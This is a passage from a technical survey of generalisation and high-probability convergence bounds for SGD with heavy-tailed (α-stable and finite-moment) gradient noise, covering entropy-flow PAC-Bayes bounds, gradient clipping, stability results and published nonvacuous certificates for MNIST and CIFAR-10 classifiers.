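$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)=-\sigma^\alpha B_t-\mathbb E_{Q_t}\big\langle\nabla\hat F,\nabla\ln v_t\big\rangle.$$

The difference is in how the noise pulls the posterior back. With Gaussian noise, the pull is proportional to the relative Fisher information $I_t=\mathbb E_{Q_t}\|\nabla\ln v_t\|^2$. With jumps, it is proportional to the Bregman integral

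$$B_t=C\iint\Big[v\ln\frac{v}{v'}-v+v'\Big]\,p(w)\,\frac{dz\,dw}{\|z\|^{d+\alpha}},\qquad v=v_t(w),\quad v'=v_t(w+z),$$

which compares the density ratio at the two ends of every possible jump.

The standard way to control the gradient term is to split it into a squared gradient and a multiple of $I_t$, which the noise must then cancel. But the Bregman integral contains no gradient of $v_t$, so it cannot cancel $I_t$ directly.

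Dupuis and Şimşekli get around this by sorting the jumps by length. They show that

$$B_t=\frac{C\,S_d}{2d}\int_0^\infty I_t(r)\,r^{1-\alpha}\,dr,\qquad I_t(0)=I_t,$$

where $S_d$ is the surface area of the unit sphere. For very short jumps, $I_t(r)$ is close to the Fisher information. They then assume that some length $R>0$ satisfies $I_t(r)\ge I_t/2$ for all $r\le R$, at all times and for almost every dataset. Keeping only the jumps shorter than $R$ gives $B_t\ge I_t/(4K)$, with

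$$K(\alpha,d)=\frac{(2-\alpha)\,\Gamma(1-\frac\alpha2)\,d\,\Gamma(\frac d2)}{\alpha\,2^\alpha\,\Gamma(\frac{d+\alpha}2)\,R^{2-\alpha}}.$$

The gradient term is at most $\frac{K}{\sigma^\alpha}\mathbb E\|\nabla\hat F\|^2+\frac{\sigma^\alpha}{4K}I_t$, and the noise cancels the second part. Integrating over time and inserting the result into their PAC-Bayes bound for sub-Gaussian losses gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the dataset,

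$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}(w_T)]\le2s\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{K}{\sigma^\alpha}\int_0^T\mathbb E\|\nabla\hat F(w_t)\|^2dt+\Lambda+\ln\frac3\delta\right)}.$$

The expectations average over the training noise, and $\Lambda$ is the divergence of the initial weights from the prior. $\Lambda$ is zero if training starts from the heavy-tailed prior and infinite if it starts from a fixed point.

As $\alpha$ approaches 2, $K$ tends to 1/2 for any number of weights. The corresponding constant in the Gaussian path sum is 1/4, so the limit is twice as large. The extra factor of 2 comes from the 1/2 in the assumption about $R$.

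That assumption is the theorem's weak point. By continuity, some positive $R$ always works for one dataset at one time, but no single $R$ is guaranteed to work for all datasets and times, and Dupuis and Şimşekli say that they cannot formally estimate it. If the process also contains Gaussian noise with inverse temperature $\beta$, the assumption is unnecessary. The Fisher information then comes from the Gaussian part, and the factor in front of the integral is $\beta/4$, regardless of the jumps.

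The bound also grows with training time. In the Gaussian case, a log-Sobolev inequality makes the effect of early gradients fade. The known counterpart of this inequality for α-stable distributions contains the Bregman integral with $v$ and $v'$ exchanged, and the two integrals have no obvious relation. Dupuis and Şimşekli make the effect of early gradients fade again by replacing the KL divergence with a squared divergence, for which exchanging $v$ and $v'$ does not change the integral. The resulting single-draw bound contains an average of $v_t^2\|\nabla\hat F\|^2$ over the prior, which is hard to compute.

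### When heavier tails help

For a large network, $K$ is close to $P_\alpha(d/R^2)^{1-\alpha/2}$, where $P_\alpha$ falls from 1.25 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.5 at $\alpha=2$. With $d_0=d/R^2$, the factor in front of the integral becomes

$$\frac{K}{\sigma^\alpha}\approx\frac{P_\alpha\,d_0}{(\sigma\sqrt{d_0})^\alpha}.$$

Heavier tails increase this factor if $\sigma\sqrt{d_0}$ is above 1 and reduce it if $\sigma\sqrt{d_0}$ is well below 1. Dupuis and Şimşekli call this a phase transition. Comparing the two ends of the range of $\alpha$, with $P_\alpha$ included, gives a threshold of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$.

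They tested the prediction with two-layer networks on a tenth of the MNIST training images. They trained the networks with full-batch gradients of the cross-entropy for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, using ten values of $\alpha$ from 1.6 to 2, ten widths and ten random seeds. The bound used the error rate as its loss, which is bounded and so satisfied the sub-Gaussian assumption.

In the smaller networks, heavier tails correlated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The correlation changed sign at about 80,000 weights, as the theory allows. With $\sigma=0.01$, this puts $R$ between 2.8 and 7, depending on the threshold used. As the noise scale varied, a linear classifier with 7,840 weights showed a similar change at about $\sigma=0.3$, which implies $R\approx26$. For two-layer networks on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the estimate of $R$ was about 11.

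The experiments support the existence of two regimes more strongly than they support the formula for the boundary between them. Because $R$ is unknown, the theory does not predict where the sign should change. The analysis also assumes that $R$ does not depend on $\alpha$, $\sigma$ or $d$. The computed bound followed the measured gap well at $R=1$ and almost perfectly at $R=15$, but it overestimated the gap.

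Jumps made the accuracy gap so erratic that Dupuis and Şimşekli discarded the largest 15% of values over the last 2,000 steps before averaging the rest. But the theorem bounds the full average, including the rare large gaps. For a two-layer ReLU network, the integral in the theorem is infinite when $\alpha<2$. After a huge jump, the network misclassifies many images, and the gradient grows in proportion to the weights, whose mean square is infinite. An estimate from ten runs is finite anyway. The linear classifier doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is bounded.

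### A shorter argument for finite steps

For the algorithm that a computer actually runs, the step-by-step comparison used for SGLD also works, without the assumption about $R$. Once $A_k$ is known, the noise in a step is Gaussian. Let the prior path use the same random $A_k$ and the same weight decay, but no gradient. By convexity, the divergence added by one step is at most the Gaussian formula averaged over $A_k$:

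$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\eta^2\|g_k\|^2}{2\,\eta^{2/\alpha}\sigma^2A_k}\right]=\frac{\Gamma(1+\frac2\alpha)}{4\sigma^2}\,\eta^{2-2/\alpha}\,\|g_k\|^2,$$

because $\mathbb E[1/A_k]=\Gamma(1+2/\alpha)/2$. Infinite variance does no harm here. The formula contains the average of $1/A_k$, so a large jump makes the two paths harder to tell apart.

This bound does not depend on the number of weights, and training can start from a fixed point. The table compares it with Dupuis and Şimşekli's estimate for a network with a million weights, using the running example's 10,000 steps of size 0.01, gradients of length 1 and $\sigma^2=1/200$. Their estimate takes $\Lambda=0$.

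| $\alpha$ | Entropy flow, $R=1$ | Entropy flow, $R=7$ | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 nats | 10,000 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1.8 | 26,600 nats | 18,000 nats | 8,800 nats |
| 1.6 | 72,400 nats | 33,300 nats | 17,900 nats |

With 50,000 examples and a loss in $[0,1]$, the last column gives bounds of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.42 at 95% confidence.

The entropy flow is better than the step-by-step sum when the steps are very small. At a fixed total training time, halving the step size multiplies the sum by $2^{2/\alpha-1}$, or 1.19 at $\alpha=1.6$. In the continuous limit the sum is infinite, because an observer who sees a whole path of pure jumps can work out the drift exactly. The entropy flow avoids this by comparing only the current weights.

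The step-by-step bound has no phase transition. At a fixed $\sigma$ and a step size below 1, heavier tails always increase the bound, mainly because they shrink the noise scale per step, $\eta^{1/\alpha}\sigma$. So the phase transition in Dupuis and Şimşekli's bound may reflect their method of proof as much as the behaviour of training, although their experiments found a change of sign.

### Earlier routes

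One earlier approach to heavy-tailed training used algorithmic stability. In *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*, Raj, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compare two runs with the same kind of noise on datasets that differ in one example. They bound the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the final weights, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss in the bound changes at a limited rate as the weights change, the expected gap is at most a constant divided by $n$.

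Unlike Dupuis and Şimşekli's bound, this bound does not grow with training time, but its constant grows like $d^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For a million weights and $\alpha=1.8$, this factor is about $2.5\times10^8$, or 5,000 after dividing by 50,000 examples. The corresponding factor in Dupuis and Şimşekli's divergence, $d^{1-\alpha/2}$, is about 4. For a bounded loss, the conversion for uniformly stable algorithms would turn the stability result into a high-probability bound, but the dependence on dimension would remain.

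Another problem is that the version for finite steps adds a term proportional to $\eta^{2/\alpha-1}$, which does not shrink with more data. With a step size of $\eta=0.01$ and $\alpha=1.8$, the factor $\eta^{2/\alpha-1}$ is still about 0.6.

*Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Dang, 2025) extends the stability approach to momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For quadratic losses and heavy-tailed noise, the bound is worse with momentum than without it.

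Another approach starts from the geometry of the training path. An α-stable path is a fractal whose dimension is at most $\alpha$, so heavier tails confine it to a smaller set. Şimşekli and others used this in 2020 to bound the largest gap anywhere along the path, roughly by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha+I(\text{path};S)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}}.$$

The term $I(\text{path};S)$ measures how much the whole path reveals about the dataset. Nobody knows how to compute it, and it can be infinite.

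*From Mutual Information to Expected Dynamics* (Dupuis and Viallard, 2023) replaces the mutual information term with the distance between the training path and a hypothetical path that follows the gradient of the population loss. Both paths receive the same jumps, which cancel, leaving only the difference between the two gradients. This difference shrinks with more data, but its effect can build up exponentially over the training time $T$. If the curvature is at most $h$, the bound on the distance contains the factor $(e^{hT}-1)/h$. With $h=1$ and $T=10$ this factor is about 22,000, while $\sqrt n$ is only about 224 for $n=50{,}000$. The paper's PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to weights drawn near a random point on the path, divides the large constants by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, but it still requires a sub-Gaussian loss.

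### Heavy tails in the loss as well

Most published work still restricts either the noise or the loss. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues extend entropy flow to general Markov algorithms but still assume a sub-Gaussian loss. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes generalisation under weak moment conditions as "largely unexplored" for non-convex problems.

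For nonnegative losses, though, existing results can already be combined in some cases. The one-sided bound for losses with a finite $p$-th moment, $1<p\le2$, holds for every posterior, including a heavy-tailed one, and can use either estimate of the divergence. However, $M$, the $p$-th moment of the loss averaged over the posterior, is hard to control because the weights are occasionally extremely far from the centre of the distribution.

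If the gradients have length at most $G$, then training and pure weight decay, started from the same weights and given the same jumps, stay within $G/\lambda$ of each other. The trained weights therefore have the same tails as the α-stable process without gradients, with finite moments only below order $\alpha$. If the loss grows like $\|w\|^k$, then $M$ is finite only if $kp<\alpha$, which requires $k<\alpha$ because $p$ must exceed 1.

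**Linear growth, $k=1$.** The absolute error of a linear regression and the cross-entropy of a linear classifier both grow in proportion to the weights. Any $p$ between 1 and $\alpha$ works if the data also have a finite $p$-th moment. On any given dataset the gradients are bounded, so the divergence estimates are finite too. This gives a high-probability upper bound without assuming that either the loss or the training noise is sub-Gaussian.

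Heavy tails weaken the bound through both its rate and $M$. Suppose the loss is absolute error, inputs have length 1, labels have no noise, and the posterior is α-stable with $\alpha=1.8$ and unit scale around the true coefficients. The average population loss is 1.27, whatever the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound on the gap is 1.28 at $p=1.2$, 1.14 at $p=1.5$ and 1.37 at $p=1.7$. A larger $p$ improves the rate, but $M$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches $\alpha$. With ten times as many examples and the same divergence, the bound is 0.49 at $p=1.6$.

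For squared error, which grows quadratically ($k=2$), no $p>1$ satisfies $2p<\alpha$. A better proof would not help, because the average population and training losses are both infinite, so the gap between them is undefined.

Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, analyse this case. With one weight, training settles into an α-stable distribution centred on the least-squares solution, so most runs end near it, but the expected squared error is infinite. They prove that when they measure the error by its $p$-th power, training is unstable for $p\ge\alpha$ but stable for $p<\alpha$, where the expected generalisation gap shrinks like $1/n$.

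The averaged divergence estimates also fail for squared error, because its gradient is proportional to the distance from the solution and has an infinite mean square. The divergence itself, however, is finite in the one-weight case, because the posterior and prior have tails of the same order.

A single-draw bound avoids these infinite averages. It uses the moment of the loss at the weights that training actually produced, which can be finite for every $w$. For the step-by-step comparison, the log-ratio of the two paths is

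$$\sum_k\left[\frac{\eta^2\|g_k\|^2}{2\,\eta^{2/\alpha}\sigma^2A_k}-\frac{\eta\,\langle g_k,G_k\rangle}{\eta^{1/\alpha}\sigma\sqrt{A_k}}\right].$$

The programmer generated every $A_k$ and $G_k$, so she can compute this sum from the run. The sum is finite for each run even when its average is not. The earlier lower bound on the ratio of training loss to population loss, for squared error in linear regression with Gaussian inputs and label noise, therefore applies to that run with the log-ratio in place of the divergence.

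Depth makes the averaged version harder to use. The outputs of a ReLU network without biases grow like $\|w\|^k$, where $k$ is the number of layers, and so does its cross-entropy on misclassified examples. With two or more layers, α-stable noise in all the weights therefore makes the average cross-entropy infinite. The error rate stays between 0 and 1, so a developer with a finite bound on the divergence can still certify its average.

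## Does reaching a low training loss with high probability require sub-Gaussian gradient noise?

A bound on the generalisation gap limits the population loss only when combined with the training loss. A developer can measure the training loss after training, but a guarantee made before training requires a proof that SGD will reach a low one. A PAC-Bayes bound averages over runs, so a low average training loss is enough. A single-draw bound covers one run, so optimisation must also succeed with high probability, and any power of $1/\delta$ in the optimisation result also appears in the overall guarantee.

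Sub-Gaussian gradient noise is sufficient for reaching a low training loss with high probability, but not necessary. Plain SGD can also do this under somewhat heavier tails. If the noise has only finite variance, the error of plain SGD generally grows as a power of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. Clipping the gradients removes that polynomial factor.

### Where the noise enters the proof

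Let $\varepsilon_k=g_k-\nabla\hat L(w_k)$ be the gradient noise at step $k$, let $h$ limit the curvature of the training loss in every direction, and take a constant step size $\eta\le1/h$. Expanding the training loss to second order at each step and adding up the steps gives

$$\frac\eta2\sum_{k<T}\|\nabla\hat L(w_k)\|^2\le\Delta-\eta(1-h\eta)\sum_{k<T}\langle\nabla\hat L(w_k),\varepsilon_k\rangle+\frac{h\eta^2}2\sum_{k<T}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2,$$

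where $\Delta$ is the initial training loss minus the lowest possible one. Madden, Dall’Anese and Becker (2024), in *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise*, start from this inequality and bound the two noise sums separately.

The terms of the first sum form a martingale difference sequence: given everything that happened before step $k$, the $k$-th term has mean zero. The terms are not independent, because earlier noise affects later weights, but the exponential argument from the PAC-Bayes proof still works one step at a time. Suppose that

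$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\|\varepsilon_k\|^2/K^2}\,\big|\,\text{past}\big]\le2.$$

The noise is then sub-Gaussian in every direction, with parameter at most $1.3K$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the first sum contributes at most a multiple of $\eta K^2\ln(2/\delta)$, plus half of the left side, which can be subtracted. The same condition controls the second sum directly, because the expectation of $\exp(\sum_k\|\varepsilon_k\|^2/K^2)$ is at most $2^T$. Together, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

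$$\frac1T\sum_{k<T}\|\nabla\hat L(w_k)\|^2\le\frac{4\Delta}{\eta T}+1.4\,h\eta K^2+\frac{16K^2\ln(2/\delta)}{T}.$$

With $h=K=\Delta=1$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.060 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.077 at $\delta=10^{-6}$. If we use only the variance of the same noise, we can show that the average over runs is at most 0.027. Markov's inequality then gives a bound of 0.54 at $\delta=0.05$ and about 27,000 at $\delta=10^{-6}$.

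Near a saddle point or a poor local minimum, the gradient is small but the training loss can still be high. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules this out by requiring $\|\nabla\hat L(w)\|^2\ge2\mu(\hat L(w)-\min\hat L)$ for some $\mu>0$. Assuming this condition and sub-Gaussian noise, Madden and colleagues prove that the final training loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $hK^2\ln(e/\delta)/(\mu^2T)$.

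### What one bad step can do

Suppose SGD estimates the mean of 50,000 numbers, one of which is 224 while the others are all about −0.0045. Their mean is zero and their variance is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.01. Whenever SGD draws the outlier, the estimate jumps by about 2.24 and then takes hundreds of steps to return. SGD has a 0.2% chance of drawing the outlier in the last 100 steps, and if it does, the training loss ends at least 0.33 above its minimum. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the chance of ending that far above the minimum would be about $10^{-30}$.

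*From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. For any target $r$ on the squared distance to the minimum, and any small enough $\delta$, there is a strongly convex problem on which SGD with a constant step size needs at least about

$$\frac{v}{\mu\sqrt{r\,\delta}}$$

steps to reach the target with probability $1-\delta$. Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu$ the smallest curvature. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raises this minimum 100-fold.

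*Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Liu, 2025) gives a different argument for the usual decreasing steps, $\eta/\sqrt k$ with $\eta\le1$. It uses a single weight $w$ between −1 and 1, with loss $|w|$. Each stochastic gradient is the sign of $w$ times an independent Pareto variable with mean 1, whose tail falls like $x^{-b}$ with $b$ slightly above 2, so the variance is finite.

Suppose that for every $k$ and $\delta$, $|w_k|$ were at most $k^{-c}$ times a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta=1/k^2$, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many failures occur, and $|w_k|$ eventually stays below $k^{-c}$ up to logarithmic factors. But step $k$ attempts a jump larger than $k^{-(b-2)/(2b)}$ with probability proportional to $1/k$. These probabilities have an infinite sum and the draws are independent, so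 infinitely many such jumps occur. The weight is well away from zero either before or after each one, so $c$ can be at most $(b-2)/(2b)$. At $b=2.02$ the best possible rate is about $k^{-0.005}$, which falls by only 10% over a billion steps.

Liu notes that the argument does not cover other step sizes or the average of the weights over the run. Averaging would help in the mean-estimation example, where one jump moves the average over 10,000 steps by only about 0.02.

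For noise with infinite variance, averaging does not remove the problem in general. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) considers any method that outputs the starting point plus a combination of the stochastic gradients with coefficients fixed in advance. This includes the last weights of SGD, their average, and standard forms of momentum. If the noise is α-stable, its contribution to the output is also α-stable, and with probability $\delta$ it exceeds the total contribution of the true gradients. If the noise is only assumed to have a finite $p$-th moment with $1<p<2$, then for any $\alpha$ between $p$ and 2, the error on some convex problem is at least of order $\delta^{-1/\alpha}\,T^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$.

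Their hard problem has an unbounded domain, and they have not proved the matching result for a bounded one. On a bounded domain, SGD still achieves the best possible expected error for convex problems, even with infinite variance. For smooth non-convex problems, they show that the number of steps must grow like $\delta^{-1/(p-1)}$ under every non-increasing step-size schedule fixed in advance. At $p=1.5$, making $\delta$ ten times smaller requires 100 times as many steps.

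Training several times, the earlier remedy for expected-value bounds, also avoids this penalty if the average excess training loss is finite. The runs can use the same data with new seeds, because the goal is a low training loss. With 20 runs, the chance that every run's excess is more than twice the average is less than one in a million. The single-draw bound must cover all 20 runs, which adds only $\ln20\approx3$ nats, but training takes 20 times the computation.

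### Noise with all its moments

Madden and colleagues ask how heavy the noise can be before plain SGD loses its logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$. They study sub-Weibull noise, which satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{(\|\varepsilon_k\|/K)^{1/\theta}}\,\big|\,\text{past}\big]\le2.$$

The noise is sub-Gaussian at $\theta=1/2$ and sub-exponential at $\theta=1$, and larger $\theta$ allows heavier tails. Above $\theta=1$ the moment generating function can be infinite, so the proof truncates each noise term at $\ln(T/\delta)^\theta$ times its scale. The probability that any of the $T$ terms exceeds its truncation level is at most $2\delta$, and the truncated terms have a usable moment generating function for small $\lambda$.

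Up to powers of $\ln T$, the average squared gradient is then of order $\ln(1/\delta)^{2\theta}/\sqrt T$. For $\theta>1/2$, the theorem also requires the gradients to have bounded length. Shaojie Li and Yong Liu weakened this requirement in 2022 to a bound on the gradient times the step size.

A power of a logarithm can still be large. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, the factor $\ln(1/\delta)^{2\theta}$ is 14 for sub-Gaussian noise ($\theta=1/2$), 191 at $\theta=1$, about 36,000 at $\theta=2$, and about 7 million at $\theta=3$, which exceeds $1/\delta$.

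Log-normal noise is heavier than any sub-Weibull noise but still has finite moments of every order. Tong and colleagues cover it with a condition they call β-heavy-tailed:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\ln^\beta\Big(1+\frac{\|\varepsilon_k\|}K\Big)\Big)\,\Big|\,\text{past}\Big]\le2,\qquad\beta>1.$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows heavier tails. Every log-normal variable satisfies the condition for some $K$ when $\beta<2$. For plain SGD on smooth losses, again with a limit on the step size times the gradient, they obtain

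$$\sum_{k\le T}\eta_k\|\nabla\hat L(w_k)\|^2=O\Big(e^{2\ln^{1/\beta}(T/\delta)}\Big(\ln\frac e\delta+\sum_{k\le T}\eta_k^2\Big)\Big).$$

The exponential factor grows more slowly than any power of $1/\delta$ but faster than any power of $\log(1/\delta)$. With $\beta=2$ and 10,000 steps, it is already large at ordinary confidence levels, at about 1,080 for $\delta=0.05$. It reaches about 14,700 at $\delta=10^{-6}$, a 14-fold increase for a 50,000-fold increase in $1/\delta$.

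These non-convex theorems bound an average over the run, so they do not identify which weights are good. Madden and colleagues solve this by picking about $\ln(1/\delta)$ steps at random and keeping the weights from the step with the smallest estimated gradient.

### How clipping restores the logarithm

Clipping shortens any stochastic gradient longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and leaves the others alone:

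$$\mathrm{clip}_\tau(g)=g\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\Big\}.$$

Suppose we know only that $\mathbb E\|g\|^p\le G^p$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2. Clipping changes $g$ only when $\|g\|>\tau$, and it then removes less than $\|g\|\le\|g\|^p\tau^{1-p}$. Clipping therefore adds a bias of at most $G^p\tau^{1-p}$, but it bounds the clipped gradient's second moment by $\tau^{2-p}G^p$ and its deviation from its mean by $2\tau$.

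To see the trade-off in isolation, hold a single weight fixed and average $T$ clipped gradients. Bernstein's inequality uses both the second moment and the limit on the deviation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average exceeds the true gradient by at most

$$G^p\tau^{1-p}+\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^{2-p}G^p\ln\frac1\delta}{T}}+\frac{2\tau\ln\frac1\delta}{3T}.$$

The table gives the values for $p=1.5$, $G=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, where the fluctuation is the sum of the last two terms.

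| Threshold $\tau$ | Bias | Fluctuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 223 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The middle row sets the clipping threshold to $\tau=G\,(T/\ln\frac1\delta)^{1/p}$, which makes all three terms proportional to $G\,(\ln\frac1\delta/T)^{(p-1)/p}$. Reducing $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$ lowers the threshold to 81 and raises their total only from 0.21 to 0.34. Without clipping, the same change in $\delta$ would increase the moment bound on the error about 1,360-fold.

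The weights change during training, so the clipped noise forms a martingale difference sequence instead of an independent sample, but a martingale version of Bernstein's inequality gives the same kind of bound. Li and Liu stress in *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping* that an inequality using only the range of the noise would not give the best rate. In the middle row, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, would give a fluctuation of 5.5 instead of 0.14.

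For smooth non-convex losses, Li and Liu show that clipped SGD reduces the average squared gradient to order $\ln(1/\delta)/T^{(2p-2)/(3p-2)}$. At $p=1.5$ this is $T^{-0.4}$, while plain SGD achieves only about $T^{-1/3}$, even at a fixed confidence level. *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) assumes a finite $p$-th moment only for the noise, not for the whole stochastic gradient, and also covers convex losses.

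*On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (Liu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the last weights of a run on a convex loss, with a step size that falls linearly to zero. The excess loss is of order $(\ln\frac1\delta/T)^{(p-1)/p}$, and no method can improve this order when the loss has bounded slope. The clipping threshold, which also appears in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), reduces to the formula above for long runs and noise with a single scale. The user therefore has to choose $\delta$ and know $p$ and the noise scale before training.

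| Result | Gradient noise | Method | What it bounds | Order, up to powers of $\ln T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madden and colleagues, with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | sub-Gaussian | plain SGD | excess training loss at the end | $\ln(1/\delta)/T$ |
| Madden and colleagues | sub-Weibull | plain SGD | average squared gradient | $\ln(1/\delta)^{2\theta}/\sqrt T$ |
| Tong and colleagues, steps of order $1/\sqrt k$ | β-heavy-tailed | plain SGD | average squared gradient | $e^{2\ln^{1/\beta}(T/\delta)}\ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt T$ |
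| Li and Liu | finite $p$-th moment | clipped SGD | average squared gradient | $\ln(1/\delta)/T^{(2p-2)/(3p-2)}$ |
| Liu, convex | finite $p$-th moment | clipped SGD | excess loss at the end | $(\ln(1/\delta)/T)^{(p-1)/p}$ |
| Liu, strongly convex | finite $p$-th moment | clipped SGD | excess loss at the end | $(\ln(1/\delta)/T)^{2(p-1)/p}$ |

Normalised SGD divides every stochastic gradient by its length, so it needs no threshold, but the bias can be worse. If two thirds of the examples have gradient −1 and one third have gradient 3, the average gradient is 1/3, but normalising each example first gives an average of −1/3, so SGD moves uphill on average. Larger mini-batches or momentum reduce this bias by averaging gradients before the division. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) credits Ashok Cutkosky and Harsh Mehta with a 2021 high-probability result for a method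 that combines clipping, normalisation and momentum.

### Stability under heavy-tailed gradient noise

Clipping also limits how much one training example can influence the final weights. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* uses this to bound the difference between the population gradient and the training gradient. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the gradient on any example by at most $\epsilon$, in root mean square over the training randomness. If the gradients on fresh data deviate from their mean with $p$-th moment at most $\sigma_p^p$, then

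$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L(w)-\nabla\hat L(w)\|\le4\epsilon+C_p\,\sigma_p\,n^{-(p-1)/p},\qquad1\le C_p\le3.$$

This bound holds in expectation, and using Markov's inequality to turn it into a high-probability bound would multiply it by $1/\delta$. Under this moment condition alone, the dependence on $1/\delta$ cannot be logarithmic, even for weights fixed in advance, because the training gradient is an ordinary average and Catoni's example applies to it. Li and Liu, and Tong and colleagues, obtain high-probability bounds on the population gradient, but they assume that the gradients of all possible examples at the starting point have a common upper limit. Their bounds also grow with the number of weights $d$, at best like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples, so they are not useful for a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples.

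For clipped SGD, two runs with the same seed on datasets that differ in one example stay identical until they draw that example, which happens with probability at most $T/n$. Even then, each run has moved at most $\tau\sum_k\eta_k$ from the start. If the curvature of every example's loss is at most $h$, this gives

$$\epsilon\le2h\tau\sqrt{\frac Tn}\,\sum_k\eta_k.$$

With $h=\tau=1$ and the running example's 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the limit on $\epsilon$ is 89, which is too large to be useful. The paper recommends a number of steps of order $n^{1/3}$, or about 37 for 50,000 examples, and its final bound on the population gradient then decreases as $n^{-(p-1)/(3(3p-2))}$. Even at $p=2$ this is only $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

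### Clipping and the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes makes better use of clipping. If SGLD clips each mini-batch gradient before adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior path uses no gradients, one step adds at most

$$\frac{\eta^2\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats to the divergence. With the earlier step size and noise level, clipping at $\tau=1$ keeps the divergence after 10,000 steps within the running example's 5,000 nats. The limit needs no moment assumption and holds on every run, so rare large gradients cannot spoil an estimate from a few runs. For a single run, the log-ratio of the path densities exceeds 5,000 by more than 245 nats with probability at most 5%.

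Clipping each example's gradient before averaging the mini-batch would also cap the largest single-example gradient norm, which appears in the high-probability bounds of Luo and colleagues. Clipping biases the gradient, which affects the training loss, but all of these bounds on the generalisation gap still hold because clipping just produces a different posterior.

This makes the choice of threshold harder. For $p=1.5$ and $G=1$, the threshold of 223 that suited the averaged gradient allows a mean squared gradient of about 15. The divergence could then reach 75,000 nats, which would raise the bound on the gap to 0.86. Lowering the threshold to 1 brings the bound back to 0.22, but it raises the limit on the bias to 1, which is also the maximum size of the true gradient.

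## Are these bounds tight enough to use, and does the tail assumption decide it?

For classification error, the tail assumption makes no difference, because the loss is 0 or 1 and is therefore sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2 whatever the data. The size of the bound depends on the training error, the KL divergence and the number of examples. The best certificates for image classifiers are within a few percentage points of the test error, although a held-out set often gives a tighter bound. For cross-entropy, the range of the loss also matters, especially for language models.

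### Image classifiers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) turned the MNIST digits into a two-class problem, 0–4 against 5–9. They used SGD to train a network with 471,000 weights and one hidden layer of 600 units on 55,000 images. They then placed a Gaussian around the final weights and adjusted its mean and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was an isotropic Gaussian centred on the initial weights.

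The divergence was 5,144 nats, close to the running example's 5,000. The error bound was 16.1%, and the randomised network's test error was 3.4%. With five times as many weights, the divergence rose only to 8,558 nats and the bound to 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. On the same two-class task, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) reported a bound of 2.2% and a test error of 1.5%.

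Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, trained the Gaussian to minimise the bound from the start. For a small convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, with a data-free prior, the certificate was 21.7% and the test error was 5.1%. Ordinary training of the same network gave a test error of 0.9%. Weakening the penalty on the divergence lowered the randomised network's test error to 1.1% but raised the certificate to 49.7%.

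The same trade-off appears with SGLD. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues quote 2018 results by Dziugaite and Roy for a fully connected network on MNIST. Raising the inverse temperature from 3,000 to 100,000 reduced the test error from 12% to 6% but increased the bound from 21% to 65%.

Data-dependent priors give much smaller certificates. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's mean on half of MNIST, the convolutional network's certificate fell to 1.6%, with a test error of 1.0%. A 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a prior trained on 70% of the data, had a certificate of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

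The published values are slightly too small. They match the stated formula only if the sample size includes the examples used to train the prior. Counting only the remaining 15,000 CIFAR-10 images raises the 16.7% value to about 17.6%.

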